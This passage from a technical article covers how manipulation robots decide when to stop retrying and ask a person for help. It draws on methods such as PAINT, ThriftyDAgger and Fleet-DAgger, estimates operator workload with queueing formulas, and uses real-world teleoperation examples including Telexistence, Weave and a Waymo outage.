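| STALL | The motion stopped without a clear result | Stop safely |
| TIMEOUT | The attempt ran out of time | Stop safely |

After any of the last four, the robot can also ask the user a question if the next step depends on what the user wants.

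Suppose someone asks a robot for the red cup and its fingers close without gripping anything. The robot tries again. If the second grasp is also empty, it asks the user. If it picks up a blue cup, the grasp is labeled SUCCESS, but the camera check fails and the robot also asks the user. If the red cup slips out during the lift, the robot stops.

The loop has to end because only EMPTY leads to another attempt, it can do so only once, and every attempt has a time limit. The robot therefore makes at most two attempts before it finishes, stops or asks. This guarantee holds only until the user replies. If the reply is "try again" and the retry count resets to zero, the loop can continue as long as the user keeps giving that answer.

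Stopping after every slip is cautious. In *FoRe*, simply grasping again after losing or missing an object rescued some episodes. The developers of the agentic loop suggest regrasping after a slip as a future extension.

In ten trials per condition on a Stretch mobile robot, the system succeeded more often than the same grasping policy making a single unmonitored attempt. Successes rose from 8 to 10 with one object on its own, from 4 to 8 when the instruction specified a colour or position, from 0 to 10 with a distracting object nearby, and from 1 to 10 with several identical targets. Retrying probably explains little of this improvement, because in a separate comparison the full system succeeded in all ten trials, a version without retries in nine, and a version that didn't mask out the other objects in four.

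Watchdog detected 43 of 50 empty grasps. If its errors are independent, it detects two empty grasps in a row only 74% of the time (0.86²), so the robot would not ask a person for help by that route in about a quarter of persistent failures. Watchdog also labelled 5 of 50 successful grasps as empty, which would make the robot retry with the object already in its gripper.

### Deciding when to ask

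A fixed count, like the one retry above, is the simplest trigger, but it doesn't depend on how serious the situation is. Two older methods estimate how serious it is from the robot's current state.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method in which the robot asks for help when it has probably done something it can't undo, such as pushing a mug out of reach. A classifier estimates the probability that the robot can still get back to its starting conditions, and the robot requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. A person supplies the training labels during resets. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the first. With a binary search, they can label 1,000 steps by checking about ten of them.

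In two simulated tasks, placing a mug and inserting a peg, PAINT requested 80 and 124 resets during training, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. This was far fewer than *Leave no Trace*, in which the robot asks for a reset after failing to reset itself. However, PAINT also needed about 1,000 and 2,100 labels, and Xie and colleagues did not test it on a real robot. In a simulated maze, the classifier labelled many harmless areas as irreversible. This helped training by keeping the robot on the useful path, but a deployed robot that strayed into such an area would call someone unnecessarily.

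PAINT can also miss a retry loop. When a robot keeps pressing a food box against a hidden lid, the box is still within reach and the robot can pull it back at any time. Nothing irreversible has happened, so PAINT does not trigger a request for help until something breaks or falls.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used two other signals. Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the same demonstrations. Risk is

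Risk = 1 − Q

where Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal, discounted so that distant success counts for less. The robot asks when either signal exceeds its threshold. The developer chooses a budget α, and the program sets each threshold so that a share α of previously visited states exceeds it.

With α at 1%, the robot completed all 20 simulated peg-insertion episodes, with an average of 1.35 human interventions per episode. The trained policy alone succeeded in 73 of 100. A real surgical robot routing a cable succeeded 15 out of 15 times with human help and 12 out of 15 without it.

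In the peg task, novelty triggered a switch to human control on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the nominal 1% budget. The budget is a share of steps, not a limit on requests per hour. For an arm that runs 25 control steps a second, 1% is one flagged step every four seconds, though many would belong to the same request. Two requests an hour would be one step in 45,000, and a developer would need a lot of data to set a threshold for something that rare.

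A user study supports letting the robot decide when to ask for help. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session and made 7.9 requests for help. With an earlier method, SafeDAgger, they completed 3.0 tasks and made 22.1 requests. When participants instead watched all three robots, without the card game, and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks.

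Later work extends these ideas to newer policies. *INSIGHT* (2025) predicts when a robot needs help by using the probabilities of the tokens, or discrete units, from which some VLAs build each action. It worked most reliably when people had labelled the training data in detail. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, UniIntervene, that calls an automatic recovery policy after a sustained drop in how promising the situation looks. The experiments kept a human override as a separate safety layer.

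Two large projects still relied on people to notice trouble. An operator supervised every training episode in *Mulligan* (2026). In part of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, operators monitored the robots and decided when to take over.

A developer can combine the triggers, so that the robot asks a person for help when it has probably done something irreversible, when the risk is high, or when it reaches its retry limit. The retry limit is the essential trigger for retry loops, because the retry count rises after every failure even if the risk estimate doesn't.

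### While the robot waits

As with any stop, the supervisor should first relax the arm's push. If the gripper is empty, the arm can then retreat the way it came. If the gripper has a secure hold on an object, putting the object down on a clear surface is usually safer than holding it, because the wait may be long and the motors heat up as the fingers keep squeezing. The arm should lower a weakly held object straight down rather than carry it sideways across the table. If the object is wedged, the arm may have to stay where it is with the force removed.

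*ARMADA* (2025), a system for sharing human help among several robots, moves the robot back to an earlier point and then lets the person take over. At first this increased the share of human control, presumably because the person had to repeat steps the robot had already done. After two rounds of further training, the share had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier system.

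The message should let the person decide without reconstructing what happened. In the agentic loop, each report contains an attempt number, the outcome label, a general status and the time. That is enough for a program but not for an operator who has just been watching another robot. For the food box, a better message would be: "Box stopped 3 cm short on both attempts, at 8 N. Possible obstacle behind it. Box is on the shelf, gripper empty, arm clear. No attempts left." The message should also include pictures from before the first attempt and after the last, and state what the robot will do if nobody answers.

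### What the person can do

The person can clarify the instruction, reset the scene, operate the arm or cancel the task. Each choice gives the supervisor a different reason to change its records.

| Choice | Useful when | What the supervisor should update |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | The robot can't tell which object the user means | The target, and the odds of success for that target |
| Reset the scene | Something is out of reach, toppled or in the way | The odds of success and the positions of objects |
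| Operate the arm | The step is possible but too hard for the policy | The step's status, plus any force and wear from the person's own motions |
| Cancel | The task isn't worth more effort | Nothing, and the task stays closed until someone orders it again |

Having a person operate the arm can work very well. In *Mulligan*, operators and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes on three real tasks, even though the policies started with low success rates. Most of the remaining episodes presumably involved mistakes that the operator couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table.

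A person at the controls can also fail. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 people on a real arm. Full remote control succeeded in 34.5% of trials and the VLA alone in 8.3%, while blending the person's commands with the VLA's motions succeeded in up to 77.4%. An operator may therefore do better by correcting the policy than by taking over completely.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action only 51.8% to 69.9% of the time, according to an estimate of each action's long-term value. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants steered a robot by placing waypoints. Novices stepped in early, and their waypoints were often badly placed, which caused detours, while experts guided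 the robot away from the places where it was failing. The force ceiling should stay active under human control, because an operator working from video can also press too hard.

### Returning control

If the robot resumes control as soon as its risk estimate falls below the threshold for asking for help, it may ask again a second later. ThriftyDAgger avoids this by setting a stricter condition for resuming than for asking. With a 1% budget, the robot asks for help when the risk is higher than in 99% of previously visited states. It resumes only when the risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's.

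A supervisor for a retrying robot also needs to check what has changed. If the person removed the lid from behind the food box, allowing one or two new attempts is reasonable, but if nothing changed, the old attempt count should stand. The totals for squeezing and wear carry over in either case.

The records should also show who completed each step. *Learning from Fleet Experience* labels every recorded action as the policy's or the operator's and uses the operator's corrections for training. Without such labels, a step completed by an operator could count as the policy's success, which would make the estimate of p in the give-up rule too high.

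### How many robots one person can cover

If each of N robots makes r requests an hour and each request takes t hours, the share of time the person is busy is

ρ = N·r·t

A robot that requests help twice an hour, for three minutes each time, needs six minutes of help per hour, or 10% of a person's time. If the person should be busy at most 60% of the time, one person can cover six robots.

The spare 40% keeps waits short. If requests arrive at random and most are brief but a few take much longer, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of t·ρ/(1 − ρ), where t is the average time to handle a request and ρ is the fraction of time spent handling requests.

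| Robots | Time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes |

The formula overstates the waits for small fleets, because a robot that is already waiting can't make another request. With six robots, the average wait is closer to two minutes. But each extra robot still adds more waiting than the one before.

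The three minutes must include the time it takes to notice the request and understand the scene. If that adds a minute, each robot needs eight minutes of a person's time an hour, and one person can cover only four robots.

On four tasks in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), one robot needed 21 to 45 seconds of help during runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would keep one person busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. If that person could be busy at most 60% of the time, they could cover 19 to 70 robots. These estimates are calculated from tests with a single robot, and the paper notes that an average doesn't limit how many robots ask for help at once or how long they wait. It also suggests pausing only the robot that needs help while the others keep working. By contrast, participants using blended control in *SAPS* gave commands 45% of the time, so under the same 60% limit one person could cover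 only one such robot.

### When many robots ask at once

The formula assumes that requests are unrelated. If the lights fail or a supplier switches to slippery packaging, all six robots may stop together. If one person then helps them in turn, taking three minutes with each, the last robot waits 15 minutes and the average wait is 7.5 minutes.

The problem gets worse if the person restarts each robot without fixing the shared cause. Suppose each robot now runs for about six minutes before it requests help again. The person is almost always busy and gets back to each robot about every 18 minutes, of which the robot spends six running, three getting help and nine waiting. A supervisor for the whole fleet should look for several similar requests within a few minutes, pause the affected task on every robot and send a single alert about the likely common cause.

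Driverless cars provide a real example, though stopping in a street has different consequences from stopping at a shelf. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sometimes asked for remote confirmation, and a spike in these requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. In its summary of a later public hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the failure appeared to lie in how the company managed its operations, not in the cars' software.

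According to an analysis published by Stanford CIS, some of the cars were blocking one another, so the order in which they got help mattered. Robots in a narrow aisle could have the same problem, and a first-come, first-served queue would not account for it.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to set that order. Their system gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends the next free person to the robot with the highest score. A person stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. In the version they recommend, robots that can't continue without a reset come first, then robots in unfamiliar situations, then robots at risk of needing a reset. But early in training, the stuck robots wait while people demonstrate the task to other robots.

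In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this order produced up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of human time as the alternatives. The supervisors were programs that switched between robots instantly, with perfect knowledge of each scene and no network faults. With four real arms and two people, the advantage was small. The ratio of ten robots to one supervisor is therefore not a staffing guideline. For arms handling fragile objects, I would also put a robot that can't wait safely ahead of one that is merely idle.

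### Remote help in shops and homes

The Tokyo company Telexistence has put shelf-stocking robots in more than 300 convenience stores, and workers in Manila monitor them around the clock. When a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a virtual-reality headset and recover it with joysticks, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. About 60 workers monitor the robots and intervene about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarises a report by the news site Rest of World. Telexistence had earlier claimed that its robots need no help 98% of the time, the South China Morning Post reported.

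The 4% figure fits the number of staff well. If each of 300 stores has one robot and each robot needs help 4% of the time, 12 robots need an operator at any moment. If operators are busy 60% of the time, 20 are needed per shift, or 60 over three shifts. The match may be a coincidence, since "4% of the time" could also mean 4% of items, and the calculation ignores days off. Neither percentage appears to come from an independent count.

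The household example is Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot from Weave. Weave says that when the robot makes a mistake it can't fix, a remote specialist takes over for five to ten seconds and then hands control back. The specialist can use cameras on the robot's head and wrists, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, so getting help also means letting a stranger see into the home. The specialist's workload depends on how often the robot needs help. Ten-second corrections would take up a sixth of a person's time if they happened every minute, but a negligible amount if they happened once an hour. Weave also claims more than 2,000 hours of folding for customers, but a New Atlas reporter calculated that this doesn't amount to much use.

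None of these figures for shops and homes includes a retry limit. A buyer should ask for that limit, the number of help requests per hour, and the share of requests that people answer in time.

### When the hand-over fails

If nobody answers within a set time, the robot should treat the silence as a "no". It can then put down anything it is still holding, park the arm and record the task as unfinished. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower limit on requests at night, when fewer operators are available. That is safe only if the robot also gives up sooner or avoids difficult tasks at night. Otherwise, it will spend more time retrying.

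If the connection to the remote operator drops, an arm moving at 100 mm per second that keeps following its last command for half a second travels another 50 mm. Remote commands should therefore expire within a fraction of a second unless new ones arrive. When they expire, the robot should reduce the force it is applying and stop. The force and speed limits have to run on the robot itself, where a network fault can't disable them.

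**The request was needless.** If half of a robot's requests are unnecessary and take as long as the others, one person can cover only half as many robots as they could without them. Operators may also start approving requests without looking. The log should record whether the person changed anything, so that the developer can adjust the thresholds.

**The person just presses "retry".** This restarts the loop with human approval. In the earlier worked example, the next attempt had an 11% chance of success after four failures, and pressing a button doesn't raise it. Resetting the scene may not be enough either. In one *Fleet-DAgger* simulation, a robot hand had to turn a cube that it often dropped, and prioritizing resets mainly gave it more chances to drop the cube again.

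The interface can require the operator to enter what has changed before it allows another attempt. "I moved the lid" justifies a new set of attempts, while "nothing" should leave only those remaining under the original limit. The count should also stay with the object when operators change shifts. Otherwise, three operators who each press "retry" twice will put the same glass through six more attempts.
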